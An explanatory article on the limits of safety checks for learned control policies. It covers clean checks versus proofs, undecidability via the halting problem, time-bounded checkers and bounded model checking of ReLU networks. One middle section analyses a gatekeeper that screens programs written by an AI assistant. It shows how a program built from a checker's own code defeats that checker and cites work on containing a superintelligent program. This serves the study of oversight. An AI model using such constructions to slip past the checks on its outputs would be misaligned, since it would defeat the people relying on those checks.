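# Why a finite safety check on a learned policy cannot prove that it is safe in deployment

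## What a safety check on a learned policy does

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. For most of the history of automatic control, engineers wrote these rules by hand. Training produces a learned policy by adjusting a mathematical function, usually a neural network, using recorded examples or trial and error, until the actions it picks score well. Learned policies play games, control walking robots and drive cars.

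A policy that scores well in training may still behave unsafely, and nobody can read a large neural network line by line to see what it will do. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the complexity that makes learned robot policies capable also makes it hard to be confident in them. People who intend to use a learned policy therefore check it by running it in a simulator or analysing a mathematical model of it. They look for unsafe behaviour until they find some or reach a limit on time, steps or trials. If they find none, they have evidence of safety, but they have a proof only under further conditions, and it is easy to lose track of which conditions a given check has met.

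### States, runs and failures

A hot-water tank described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the basic terms. The tank holds 100 litres and has a single inlet valve. Its *state* consists of the water level, the position of the valve and the time since the valve last moved. The *policy* chooses once a second whether the valve should be open or closed. The *environment model* describes what can happen next. Each second, between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. After the valve is switched, it must stay in its new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

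A *run* is a sequence of states and actions of any length, such as 60 litres, valve open; 61.5 litres, valve open; 62.5 litres, valve open; and so on. Because the model gives ranges for the flows, the same policy has many possible runs from the same starting state. The *failure condition* specifies the states that must never occur, which here are an overflowing tank and an empty one. A *violation* is a run that reaches such a state, for example by rising from 60 litres until the tank overflows.

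A policy can violate a safety condition without having chosen badly. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car. A crash is evidence against the driving policy if the policy accelerated towards a wall, but not if some object crashed into the car and no choice of action could have ruled that out.

*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) distinguishes unsafe policies from unsafe states. A policy is safe from a state if none of its possible runs from there reaches a failure. A state is unsafe if no policy can guarantee avoiding failure from it. Let V(π, s) be 1 if policy π has at least one run from state s that reaches a failure, and 0 otherwise. Let V\*(s) be the smallest value of V(π, s) over all policies. If V(π, s) = 1 and V\*(s) = 0,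 the policy is unsafe from s even though a safe policy exists; Jain and colleagues call such a state a bug. If V\*(s) = 1, replacing the policy would not help, because every policy has some run from s that reaches a failure.

An unsafe state can look harmless. Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the valve has been closed for a while. Leaving it closed carries no risk of overflow. If the policy opens it, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres may flow in and nobody may draw any water, so the level could reach 101 litres. Once the valve opens, no policy can rule out an overflow, even though the tank is not yet full and may never overflow if somebody runs a bath. Opening the valve is therefore a *fault*, a single decision that moves the system from a state where some policy could still assure safety to one where none can. Alshiekh and colleagues calculate that,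 for this tank, the valve must not open above 93 litres. The gap between fault and failure can be much longer than three seconds. In their other example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake well before anything has visibly gone wrong.

### From set-up to outcome

Anyone who runs a check must first fix the model, the starting states and the failure condition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition between tools that verify neural-network controllers. In one of its twelve problems, the policy is a cruise controller, a small network of five layers with 20 neurons each. The model is a set of equations of motion for two cars. The starting states put the car in front between positions 90 and 110 and the controlled car between 10 and 11, each with a narrow range of speeds. The car in front then brakes suddenly. A failure is any gap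 between the cars smaller than 10 units plus the distance the controlled car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. The check covers only the next 5 seconds. The network acts every tenth of a second, so the *horizon*, the number of steps of a run that the check examines, is 50.

*Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, distinguishes three search methods for a safety check: falsification, which looks for a single failing run; estimation of failure probabilities; and formal reachability analysis. Fuzzing, which generates many varied test runs, is a common falsification method. Reachability analysis computes a set large enough to contain every state the system could reach from the chosen starting states, then tests whether that set contains any failure states. It is a type of *formal verification*, which analyzes a model mathematically and proves a property,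 finds a violation or reaches no conclusion.

Whoever runs the check then sets a *budget*, the limit at which the check stops whether or not it has an answer. The budget may count steps, clock time, memory, trials or iterations. Jain and colleagues tested algorithms that decide whether a single state is safe, and allowed each attempt 30 minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory. One standard method, value iteration, almost always ran out of memory while still building its list of states. The budget limits the effort spent on the check, while the horizon is part of the question being checked, although in a plain simulation of 200 steps the same number sets both.

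A safety check often combines methods. CORA, a verification tool from the Technical University of Munich, is one of the four tools in the ARCH competition. On most problems, it first simulates random runs. If one fails, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis, because an ordinary simulation is approximate and might show a failure that cannot occur in the model. If none fails, CORA attempts a proof.

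A check can prove a property, find a violation, or reach no answer, and CORA's results include all three outcomes. Sasaki and colleagues list 23 checks run with the tool. It proved 14 of the properties, including the cruise controller's, in about three seconds. It found violations in seven checks, most of them for an aircraft collision-avoidance network that let two planes come too close when the aircraft started with certain rates of descent. It reached no answer in the other two.

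One of those two concerns a spacecraft that has to respect a speed limit for 40 seconds as it docks. The simulated approaches looked stable, but the computed set of reachable states grew so fast that it became useless for a proof, and the result after 95 seconds of computing is listed as a question mark. "Resources exhausted" is therefore a slightly loose name for this outcome, since a tool can fail because its calculations become too imprecise as well as because it runs out of time. Even a successful proof can cover less than the original problem. CORA verified a controller that balances a pole on a cart only after its developers had shrunk the range of starting states to 40 per cent of its original size in each dimension.

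### Why an unanswered question becomes a pass

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of a contest for tools that verify neural networks outside any control loop. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a timeout. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a genuine counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. A tool that finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, because it times out, crashes or returns "unknown", scores zero.

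People often record a check as a pass when it has used up its budget without finding a violation, partly because of how search tools report results. The search procedure of Jain and colleagues returns either an unsafe run or the word "failed", which means that the search did not find one. It has no output that means "safe". Someone who scans a thousand such results and sees no violations can easily conclude that the policy is safe.

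An algorithm's unfinished output can also be mistaken for proof of safety. Schmalz and Jain describe an algorithm that begins by marking every failure state 1 and every other state 0. It then works backwards, changing a state's mark to 1 whenever every available action there could lead to a state already marked 1. A 0 means the state is safe only once there are no marks left to change. Until then, they warn, it means the algorithm has not proved whether the state is safe. If an engineer stops the program at a time limit, safe states and states the program had not reached are both marked 0.

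Trials without failures are some evidence that a policy is safe. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, observe that confidence grows with more sampling, but proving that there are no failures may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples. A team with a deadline has to decide based on the trials it has run. It is a mistake to report "passed" without describing the search, because readers then can't tell how strong the evidence is.

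### Four things "no violation found" can mean

A *clean check* is one that reached its budget, or finished its bounded task, without finding a violation. Clean checks can give results of very different strength.

The weakest result comes from a search that stops before trying every run and has found no failure. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes genetic algorithms that search this way, repeatedly breeding new test cases from the most promising old ones until the test budget runs out. The result covers only the runs that the search tried, and Manganaris and colleagues say plainly that it gives no guarantee of correctness for the others. Jain and colleagues got this result on a family of block-stacking problems, where five versions of their search made 1,000 attempts each on every problem and found no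 unsafe run. The policies may be safe on those problems, or they may fail on runs that the search seldom or never produces. The number of attempts alone cannot show which is true.

A *bounded proof* covers every run in the model up to a stated horizon. The cruise-control result is a bounded proof that holds for 5 seconds. It covers all of the infinitely many combinations of position and speed in the starting ranges, which simulation could not try one by one.

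A statistical bound is a claim about chance. In statistical model checking, as Mazouni and colleagues explain, a program simulates many runs of the policy to estimate how often a property holds and how large the error in that estimate is likely to be. One group tried this on a racing problem in which a car has to reach a goal without hitting the boundary wall. If no trial ends in a crash, the results can support a statement such as "the chance of a crash per run is probably below this figure". The statement applies to runs drawn in the same way as the test runs, and the figure is not zero. An *empirical guarantee* is a claim of safety that rests on tests having found no violation, with or without such a figure.

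Only a *proven guarantee* rules out unsafe runs of any length in the model. Following every run to its end can't provide one, because a run may never end. The usual method is to find a region of states that contains all the starting states and no failures, and that runs never leave. Manganaris and colleagues describe barrier functions, which define such a region by giving every state a number, negative inside the region and positive outside. The guarantee applies only to the model, which may differ from the machine.

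### A tank that overflows at step 501

A simpler example is a tank that holds 100 units of water and starts with 50. A learned policy controls the valve and lets the level rise by 0.1 per step, with no randomness. The policy fails if the level exceeds 100. An engineer simulates the policy for 200 steps and sees no overflow.

After n steps the level is 50 + 0.1n. The level is 70 at step 200, when the check ends, and 100 at step 500, when the tank is full. At step 501 the level would be 100.1, so the tank overflows.

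The engineer's simulation was correct, and it covered everything that can happen in the first 200 steps, because a policy with one starting state and no randomness has only one possible run. The check is a bounded proof that no overflow occurs in those steps, which is the most a 200-step check can show. Repeating it 10,000 times without an overflow would give a very low statistical upper limit on the chance of an overflow within 200 steps. That limit would be correct, because the true chance is zero, but it would not apply to step 501.

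A state can be safe even when the learned policy is unsafe from it. The state at step 200, with the tank at 70, is safe because a different policy could shut the valve and keep the water at that level for good. The learned policy is unsafe from that state, and was already unsafe from the starting level of 50. If the valve takes effect at once, every state up to and including step 500 is safe in this sense, and the fault is the decision at step 500 to leave the valve open when the tank is full. The first 200 steps therefore contain neither a failure nor a fault. A person who looked at the log would probably notice the steady rise of 20 units and ask where it was heading, but the check only compares each level with 100, so it passes all 200 steps.

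## Why a clean check is not a proof

If the tank overflows at step 501, the policy is unsafe, and nothing that happens later can change that. But watching a policy run can never prove that it is safe, because the first failure may come on the next step, whether 200 or 200 million steps have passed without one.

Let B(π, s, t) mean that policy π has at least one run from starting state s that reaches a failure within t steps. Then:

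- π is unsafe if B(π, s, t) is true for some s and some t (in symbols, ∃s ∃t B(π, s, t));
- π is safe if B(π, s, t) is false for every s and every t (∀s ∀t ¬B(π, s, t)).

One pair of values for s and t is enough to show that a policy is unsafe. Safety is a claim about every pair, and there are infinitely many, since t has no upper limit. A check that tries 50 starting states for 200 steps each covers only those 50 states, and only values of t up to 200. If chance plays a part, the check covers even less, because each trial follows just one of the many possible runs from its starting state.

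A very long clean record can still mislead. Mathematicians use the logarithmic integral to estimate how many primes there are up to x. At one million, the true count is 78,498 and the estimate is 130 too high. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact-checking page that cites the original papers, reports that the estimate never falls below the true count up to 10¹⁹. But mathematicians have proved that it does near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. A policy that tested one number per step and failed the first time the estimate fell below the true count would run cleanly for 10¹⁹ steps and still be unsafe.

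### Why no procedure confirms every safe program

Besides watching a program run, a checker can read its code and reason about it, as a mathematician reasons about all numbers without trying each one. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) investigates how much this helps. He imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has no time limit, but it must back every approval with a finite certificate that a machine can verify.

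For an unsafe program, such a certificate is the number of the step at which the program performs the forbidden operation, and anyone can verify it by running the program that far. Pérez-Acle calls a class of programs *confirmable* if some procedure eventually accepts every member and never accepts a non-member, though it may run forever on a non-member. The class of unsafe programs is confirmable, but he proves that the class of safe programs is not.

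His proof rests on the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a procedure D could always answer this question correctly. A programmer could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. G loops forever if D's answer is yes and stops if it is no. When G is given its own text, either answer from D is wrong, so D cannot exist.

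So no procedure can confirm every program that runs forever. We can already confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. If a second procedure could confirm the programs that never stop, we could run both side by side and wait for one to accept. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The last step turns the question of whether a program stops into the question of whether a program is safe. Given any program M and input w, we can write a new program that simulates M on w without any visible action, then performs the forbidden operation if the simulation stops. The new program is safe exactly when M never stops on w. A procedure that could confirm that every safe program is safe could therefore also confirm that every program that runs forever does so, which is impossible. Pérez-Acle takes this construction from earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues on whether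 anyone could contain a superintelligent program.

Adding the safe programs that a checker misses will still leave others out. Pérez-Acle shows that every sound checker, meaning one that never approves an unsafe program, misses infinitely many safe ones, and that anyone with the checker's code can write one of them. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Certifying the program would therefore make it unsafe, so a sound checker never does, the search never succeeds, and the program is safe. The program is also only slightly longer than the checker. Pérez-Acle built one for each of four simple checkers, and each was less than 1,000 characters longer than its checker.

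This one-sidedness is specific to requirements that something never happen. If a program must eventually answer every request, no procedure can confirm all the programs that comply, and none can confirm all those that don't, because an answer that hasn't arrived may still come later.

### A program that waits for a counterexample

The programs in that proof are artificial, but Pérez-Acle also gives one that a beginner could write. It goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden operation if it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, and as of November 2026 nobody had proved or disproved it.

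Bounded tests do not help here, because no counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸ and the program will pass any test short enough to run. Pérez-Acle ran it with limits from 10 steps to a million, the longest run covering every even number up to 2,000,004, and it passed each time. He also ran a control program based on the false claim that every square is below one million. That program failed at step 1,001, so the test does find violations within its limit.

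Considering only small programs would not avoid the difficulty either. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. Leng (2024), in *27-state Turing machine and Goldbach's conjecture*, reported verifying a machine with only 27 internal states that stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

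Nobody has proved that the Goldbach program is safe, but some programs of the same kind have been proved safe. Suppose the program looks instead for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. Every prime qualifies as such a number because it has one prime factor, and 8 qualifies because it has three (2 × 2 × 2). *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved that every even number above 2 is such a sum. The altered program is therefore safe however long it runs, but whether the original is safe remains unsettled, even though the two programs differ in only one line.

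The Riemann hypothesis is a more famous case. It implies that the logarithmic integral's error stays within a certain band, about 550 either way at one million. Suppose a program starts at one million, counts upwards, and performs the forbidden operation if the error ever leaves the band. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI system Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and had passed the checks by the next day. The proof established that the program will never perform the forbidden operation, which no amount of running the program could have established.

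### What a time limit changes

Real systems often stop a program after a fixed time. If the limit is T steps, a checker can always find out whether the program performs the forbidden operation within that limit by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle's budget theorem shows that no checker that is always right can answer sooner by reading the code.

Let D be such a checker. The proof constructs a program, d, that contains the text of D, the number T and a standard routine for reproducing d's own text. When d starts, it runs D on d's text with the limit T and takes no visible action until D returns a verdict. If the verdict is "permitted", d performs the forbidden operation, and if it is "forbidden", d stops without doing anything. Any verdict that arrives early enough for d to act on it within T steps is wrong, so a checker that is always right must take too long for d to act within that limit.

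Let t be the number of steps D takes on this input. Running D inside another program slows it down by some constant factor c, the input has length ℓ, and d needs a few further steps, c₀, to act on the verdict. On an ordinary model of a computer, the theorem then gives

c(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀.

Since ℓ grows only with the logarithm of T, t must be at least roughly T/c. Doubling the limit roughly doubles the work the checker must do on some program, even though that program's text hardly gets longer.

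Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker simulated a program for half the limit. With a limit of 1,024, it returned "permitted" after 513 steps, and the program written against it performed the forbidden operation at step 515. Checkers that searched the code for the forbidden operation, judged by the program's length or flipped a coin were also wrong about the programs written against them. Only the checker that simulated all 1,024 steps was right. It took 1,025 steps, so its verdict came too late to affect what the program did within the limit, and "permitted" was correct. But by construction, the program receives that verdict just after the limit and then performs the forbidden operation, so it is unsafe even though the check was right about the first 1,024 steps.

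A checker that is faster on every program must therefore sometimes be wrong or give no verdict. Verification tools do the latter, as when CORA returned a question mark for the docking spacecraft. The theorem does not limit how quickly a tool can prove the cases it does prove.

Because a real computer has finite memory, a long enough finite check can in principle be conclusive. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ configurations. If nothing random enters, then after 2ᵐ steps the program must have repeated a configuration, and it will keep repeating the same cycle forever. If it has done nothing forbidden by then, it never will. Similarly, the level of the 100-unit tank moves in tenths, so there are 1,001 possible levels from empty to full. If the policy looks only at the level, the tank must return to an earlier level within 1,001 steps unless the policy fails first. A clean check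 of 1,001 steps would therefore have proved the policy safe for all time, but the engineer stopped at 200.

For most systems, 2ᵐ is too large to check. With 64 bits of memory and a billion steps a second, the check could take 585 years. A simulator that stored only the positions and speeds of two cars, as four 64-bit numbers, would have 256 bits of memory and about 10⁷⁷ configurations. Pérez-Acle shows that no shortcut works in every case, because any checker that is always correct needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some program with m bits of memory. It also needs about as much memory as the programs it checks.

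### The same limit for neural networks

A learned policy is more restricted than an arbitrary program. Most networks in this field consist of *ReLU* units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a *piecewise-linear* function, which applies one of finitely many linear formulas depending on where the input lies. The network has no loops and always finishes after a fixed number of operations, so one might expect questions about it to be easier to answer.

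*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) cites a proof that, for a single pass through a network, an algorithm can always determine whether any input from one region leads to an output in another, though this can take very long. But a policy acts repeatedly, and each action changes the state from which it chooses the next, so the environment's state can serve as the memory that the network lacks.

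Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, prove that this is enough to make the general problem undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers it correctly in every case. They show that a ReLU network and an environment whose rule for the next state is also piecewise linear can together imitate any Turing machine. The environment's state records the machine's internal state, the symbol it is reading, and two numbers that encode the tape to the left and right.

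A single number can store the contents of a tape. In decimal, suppose the symbols to the right of the machine's position are 1, 2, 0 and 1, stored as 0.1201. Moving one place right multiplies this number by 10, which gives 1.201. The whole-number part, 1, is the symbol the machine now reads, and 0.201 stores the rest. The symbol it leaves behind is added to the number that stores the symbols to the left, and the sum is divided by 10. Each operation is linear once the symbol is known, so a piecewise-linear rule can carry out every move. The environment can do all of this while the network does nothing, or the network can do it in a trivial environment.

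We can define failure as the Turing machine stopping. The system starts in one state and involves no chance, so it has only one run, and that run avoids failure forever exactly when the machine never stops. A method that decided safety for all such systems would therefore solve the halting problem. Akintunde and colleagues state their theorem for whether the system eventually reaches a given condition, but because there is only one run, answering that question also settles whether the system avoids the condition forever.

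Schilling and Zimmermann reach the same conclusion using only whole numbers, so the result does not depend on numbers with unlimited decimal places. Their network imitates a simpler machine that has two counters and a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. The network takes the line number and the two counts as input and outputs their next values, which the environment returns unchanged as the new state. The network has whole-number weights and six hidden layers, and it always starts from (0, 0, 0). Safety is undecidable even for systems this simple, because the counters can grow without limit.

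Violations can be confirmed here too. From a single starting state, one can compute each state in turn and test whether it is a failure. Nobody can do this for every starting state in a continuous range, but Schilling and Zimmermann show that another procedure eventually finds any violation if the environment is simple enough. These environments include ones that switch between several linear rules, which can describe the motion of cars under adaptive cruise control.

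### How far the theorems reach

These are worst-case results about methods that must handle every system. A particular policy can still be proved safe, often easily. If a policy for the 100-unit tank opens the valve only when the level is below 90, and the level rises by at most 0.1 per step, the water never goes above 90.1. That argument covers every future step without running any of them. If the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent, some safe programs cannot be proved safe from them, but nobody has reason to expect a valve controller to be one of these programs. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms and misbehaves only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but proving it safe would mean proving their consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency.

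The theorems also do not show that training produces troublesome networks. Schilling and Zimmermann design their network by hand to imitate a machine, and Pérez-Acle writes his hardest programs to defeat a particular checker. In his simulations of random programs, violations that came late enough to escape a modest test were rare.

A checker can also avoid the problem by rejecting some safe programs. The verifier that screens extensions to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, admits only programs that it can prove safe. Cruder methods reject more safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible model of a certain type with three, four or five states, and tried the simplest rule, which admits a model only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The rule never admitted an unsafe model, but it admitted only 71.9 per cent of the safe ones with three states and 47.3 per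 cent of those with five. Applying such a rule to learned policies would mean sending many safe ones back for redesign.

When a clean check on a real policy falls short of a proof, the reason is usually that the search was incomplete, and seldom that the problem is undecidable. The 1,000 attempts that Jain and colleagues made on each block-stacking problem left other runs untried, and the 200-step tank check stopped 301 steps too early. A longer check would have helped with the tank, and more attempts might have helped with block stacking.

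Methods that cover all runs at once also stop after a limited number of steps, mostly because of the computation required. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) explains how this computation grows when a tool calculates the exact set of reachable states. If a ReLU unit is on for some of the states under analysis and off for others, the tool has to track both cases. The description of the set grows in proportion to the number of such units, counted again at every step, so a larger network, a wider range of starting states or a longer run all make it bigger. The paper's method treats a limited number of these units exactly and approximates the rest. This keeps the description manageable, but the calculated set may then include states that the system can never reach, and if one of those is a failure state, the tool cannot prove safety.

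Many tools do not try to prove that a policy stays safe indefinitely. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which presents a method for verifying neural-network controllers, includes the number of time steps, T, in its definition of the system, along with the network and the starting states. A successful proof therefore covers only those T steps.

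## Checking every run up to a fixed number of steps

The undecidability that Akintunde and colleagues proved depends on runs of unlimited length, so it does not apply when an engineer fixes the number of steps in advance. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) prove in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* that when the policy and the environment are both piecewise linear, an algorithm can always determine whether a requirement about a fixed number of steps holds.

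The usual method is *bounded model checking*, which covers every run of up to k steps from every starting state in a chosen set. It combines these runs into one list of constraints for a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy the constraints or proves that none exist.

### Building the question

The engineer builds the list of constraints in four steps:

1. Write down k copies of the network and k copies of the environment's rule, one pair for each step, with separate variables in each copy.
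2. Link the copies, so that the state that comes out of one step goes into the next.
3. Require the first state to lie in the starting set.
4. Require at least one of the states to meet the failure condition.

Let I(s) mean that s is a possible starting state, T(s, s′) that the policy and environment can move from s to s′ in one step, and F(s) that s is a failure. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the solver has to find states s₀, s₁, …, sₖ such that

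I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (F(s₀) ∨ … ∨ F(sₖ)).

Such states exist exactly when some run from the starting set fails within k steps.

Suppose the 100-unit tank, whose level rises by 0.1 per step, can start at any level from 50 to 75. A 200-step check tests whether any values satisfy 50 ≤ s₀ ≤ 75, s₁ = s₀ + 0.1, s₂ = s₁ + 0.1 and so on, with at least one level above 100. No values do, because the level after 200 steps is at most 95, so this one check rules out an overflow within 200 steps for every starting level in the range.

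If the engineer widens the starting range to 85, the solver can return a run that starts at 85 and overflows at step 151. The run that starts at 50 and overflows at step 501 passes through 85 on the way, so a 200-step check from the wider set can catch a failure that is 501 steps from the original start. However, a wide set may include states that the system never reaches, and a failure from one of those is a false alarm.

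### One ReLU in linear constraints

Many solvers accept only linear constraints, and a ReLU is not linear, because its graph bends at zero. Akintunde and colleagues use a standard device called the big-M method, which adds a variable δ that must be either 0 or 1. Let z be the ReLU's input, y its output, and l and u limits such that z always lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The constraints are

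y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·δ, y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

Suppose l = −4 and u = 6. If z = 3, setting δ = 0 would require y to be at most 0 and at least 3, which is impossible. So δ must be 1, and the constraints leave only y = 3. If z = −2, setting δ = 1 would require y to be at most −2 and at least 0, so δ must be 0 and y = 0. In both cases the constraints allow only the ReLU's output.

A *mixed-integer linear program* is a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU in each copy of the network needs its own δ, so a network with 100 ReLUs has up to 600 in a six-step check. But the engineer can drop δ if l is above zero, because the ReLU is then always on and y = z, or if u is below zero, because then y = 0. Much of the improvement in speed has come from calculating tighter values of l and u, so that fewer ReLUs need a δ.

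### What each answer proves

If the constraints are satisfiable, the solver's values give a run, step by step, from a permitted start to a failure. The engineer can replay that run in a simulator. The violation is real as long as T describes the environment exactly, but an exact T is often difficult to write. Where they cannot make T exact, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, make it include every step that could happen and perhaps some that could not. A violation may then be spurious, but a proof of safety still holds because it covers every run of the real system.

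If the constraints are unsatisfiable, the result is a proof of safety for k steps from every state in the starting set. *BernBRS* (2026) describes a method that merges several steps of a controller and its environment into one exactly equivalent network, and notes that the guarantee covers the loop given to the solver. If an engineer has simplified the environment to make it linear, the proof applies only to the simplified version.

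If the solver runs out of time at some depth, it has proved nothing new, but any proof it completed at a smaller depth still holds. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest starting with a small depth k and raising it as time allows, which gives the engineer a proof up to the last depth the solver finished.

In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) list the drawbacks of checking every run up to a fixed number of steps. The first is that it gives no guarantee for unlimited time. They add other techniques, such as k-induction and invariants, to prove more.

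### An aircraft descending towards another

Akintunde and colleagues tried bounded checking on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot once a second whether to climb, descend or carry on. It has nine ReLU networks, one for each piece of advice it could have given a second earlier, and each network has five hidden layers of 20 units. The networks take as inputs the difference in height between the two aircraft, the pilot's vertical speed and the time left until the aircraft meet horizontally.

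In the test, the other aircraft flies level and starts between 129 and 133 feet below the pilot, who is descending towards it. They will meet horizontally in 25 seconds. A vertical gap of 100 feet or less counts as a failure. In the model, the pilot can respond to each piece of advice with one of three accelerations. Each check determines whether the gap is more than 100 feet after exactly k seconds, whichever accelerations the pilot chooses.

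At a climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, the checks for seconds 1 and 2 pass and the check for second 3 fails. In the run that the tool returned, the system advises a climb every second, and the pilot accelerates upwards at 8.05 feet per second per second, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. The gap starts at 129 feet and after n seconds is 129 − 22.5n + 4.025n². It is 110.5 feet after 1 second, 100.1 feet after 2 and 97.7 feet after 3, so the check for second 2 passes by about an inch.

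The same calculation for all four climb rates in the experiment gives the following gaps in feet, with the unsafe ones in bold.

| Climb rate (ft/s) | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | 113.5 | 106.1 | 106.7 | 115.4 | 132.1 | 156.9 |
| −22.5 | 110.5 | 100.1 | **97.7** | 103.4 | 117.1 | 138.9 |
| −25.5 | 107.5 | **94.1** | **88.7** | **91.4** | 102.1 | 120.9 |
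| −28.5 | 104.5 | **88.1** | **79.7** | **79.4** | **87.1** | 102.9 |

This agrees with the tool's results, in which the aircraft is unsafe for four seconds at −28.5 and never at −19.5. By second 6 the gap is safe again at all four rates, so a check of second 6 alone would pass all four descents, although three of them break the condition before then. A bounded proof has to cover every step up to the horizon, either by checking each step separately or by requiring a failure in at least one of the states, as in the formula above.

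The failure condition here is stricter than a near-collision, which Akintunde and colleagues define as a separation of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. At second 3 the aircraft still have 22 seconds before they meet. The model of the pilot, however, is too narrow, because a real pilot could choose any acceleration within a range and the proofs cover only three values.

### What an extra second costs

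At −19.5, where the aircraft never comes too close, the fastest version of the tool took 0.6 seconds to prove that second 1 is safe and 797 seconds to prove that second 6 is. The pilot can choose among three accelerations each second, so there are 3ᵏ possible sequences after k seconds, or 3 after one second and 729 after six. This version writes a separate program for each sequence and divides the programs among eight processes. Between second 1 and second 6, the time grew almost 1,300-fold, while the number of programs grew 243-fold and the largest program grew from 3,037 constraints to 21,198.

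Akintunde and colleagues also tried combining all the sequences into one large program for the solver. The solver took 23 seconds to check second 3 at −19.5, and from second 4 onward it reached its two-hour limit.

Finding a violation was much faster than proving that there was none, because the search can stop at the first satisfiable program. At second 5, the fastest version needed 3.8 seconds to show that the −28.5 descent was unsafe and 146 seconds to show that the −19.5 descent was safe. The large single program timed out nine times in the whole experiment, and in all nine cases the other versions proved that the aircraft was safe. A timeout alone does not show safety, though, because without the other versions nobody could have told those nine cases from ones where a violation was hard to find.

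These times also depend heavily on how the engineer writes the constraints. A later version of the tool calculated tighter limits for its variables, and its single program then reached an answer at −19.5 in about 0.2 seconds for second 6 and half a second for second 10. Steeper descents were still difficult, and at −43.5 the same program ran for an hour on second 10 without reaching an answer.

Better encodings help in many cases but are unlikely to help in all of them. Akintunde and colleagues prove that checking safety over a bounded number of steps is *coNP-complete*. A violation within k steps has a short certificate, consisting of a starting state and the run that follows from it, which a computer can check quickly. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have such certificates. Checking bounded safety means determining whether no such certificate exists, which puts the problem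 in the class coNP. "Complete" means that it is at least as hard as every other problem in coNP. So unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, every method of checking bounded safety will be very slow on some systems.

The theorem applies even to a single step, because one pass through a ReLU network can already be this hard to analyse. Extra steps make the worst case harder. As Eliyahu and colleagues explain, a check might have to consider 2ⁿ cases for a network with n units, and 2ᵏⁿ cases for k copies of that network.

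Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues ran into this problem in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, an early attempt to check a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The network acts every 20 milliseconds, but an accurate simulation divides each interval into ten, and writing out all the arithmetic gave more than 400 constraints. The solver took 2 seconds to check one step, 95 seconds for two and 660 seconds for three. It reached its 15-minute limit at four steps, so the longest proof covered 0.06 seconds of balancing.

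They then added routines to the solver that calculate the effect of a whole step at once, without exposing the intermediate arithmetic. On the same simple property, the solver could now check 500 steps (10 seconds of balancing) in 75 seconds. For a more demanding property, they reported results only up to 10 steps. They concluded that they could still handle only fairly small numbers of steps and very basic safety properties.

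### Congestion control, video streaming and job scheduling

Eliyahu and colleagues built a tool called whiRL to apply bounded model checking to policies that manage computer systems. These policies suit the method because their networks are small. The networks can be small because engineers have already reduced the raw data to a few meaningful measurements. The team tested Aurora, which sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet; Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of the next few seconds of a video; and DeepRM, which assigns jobs to machines in a computing cluster.

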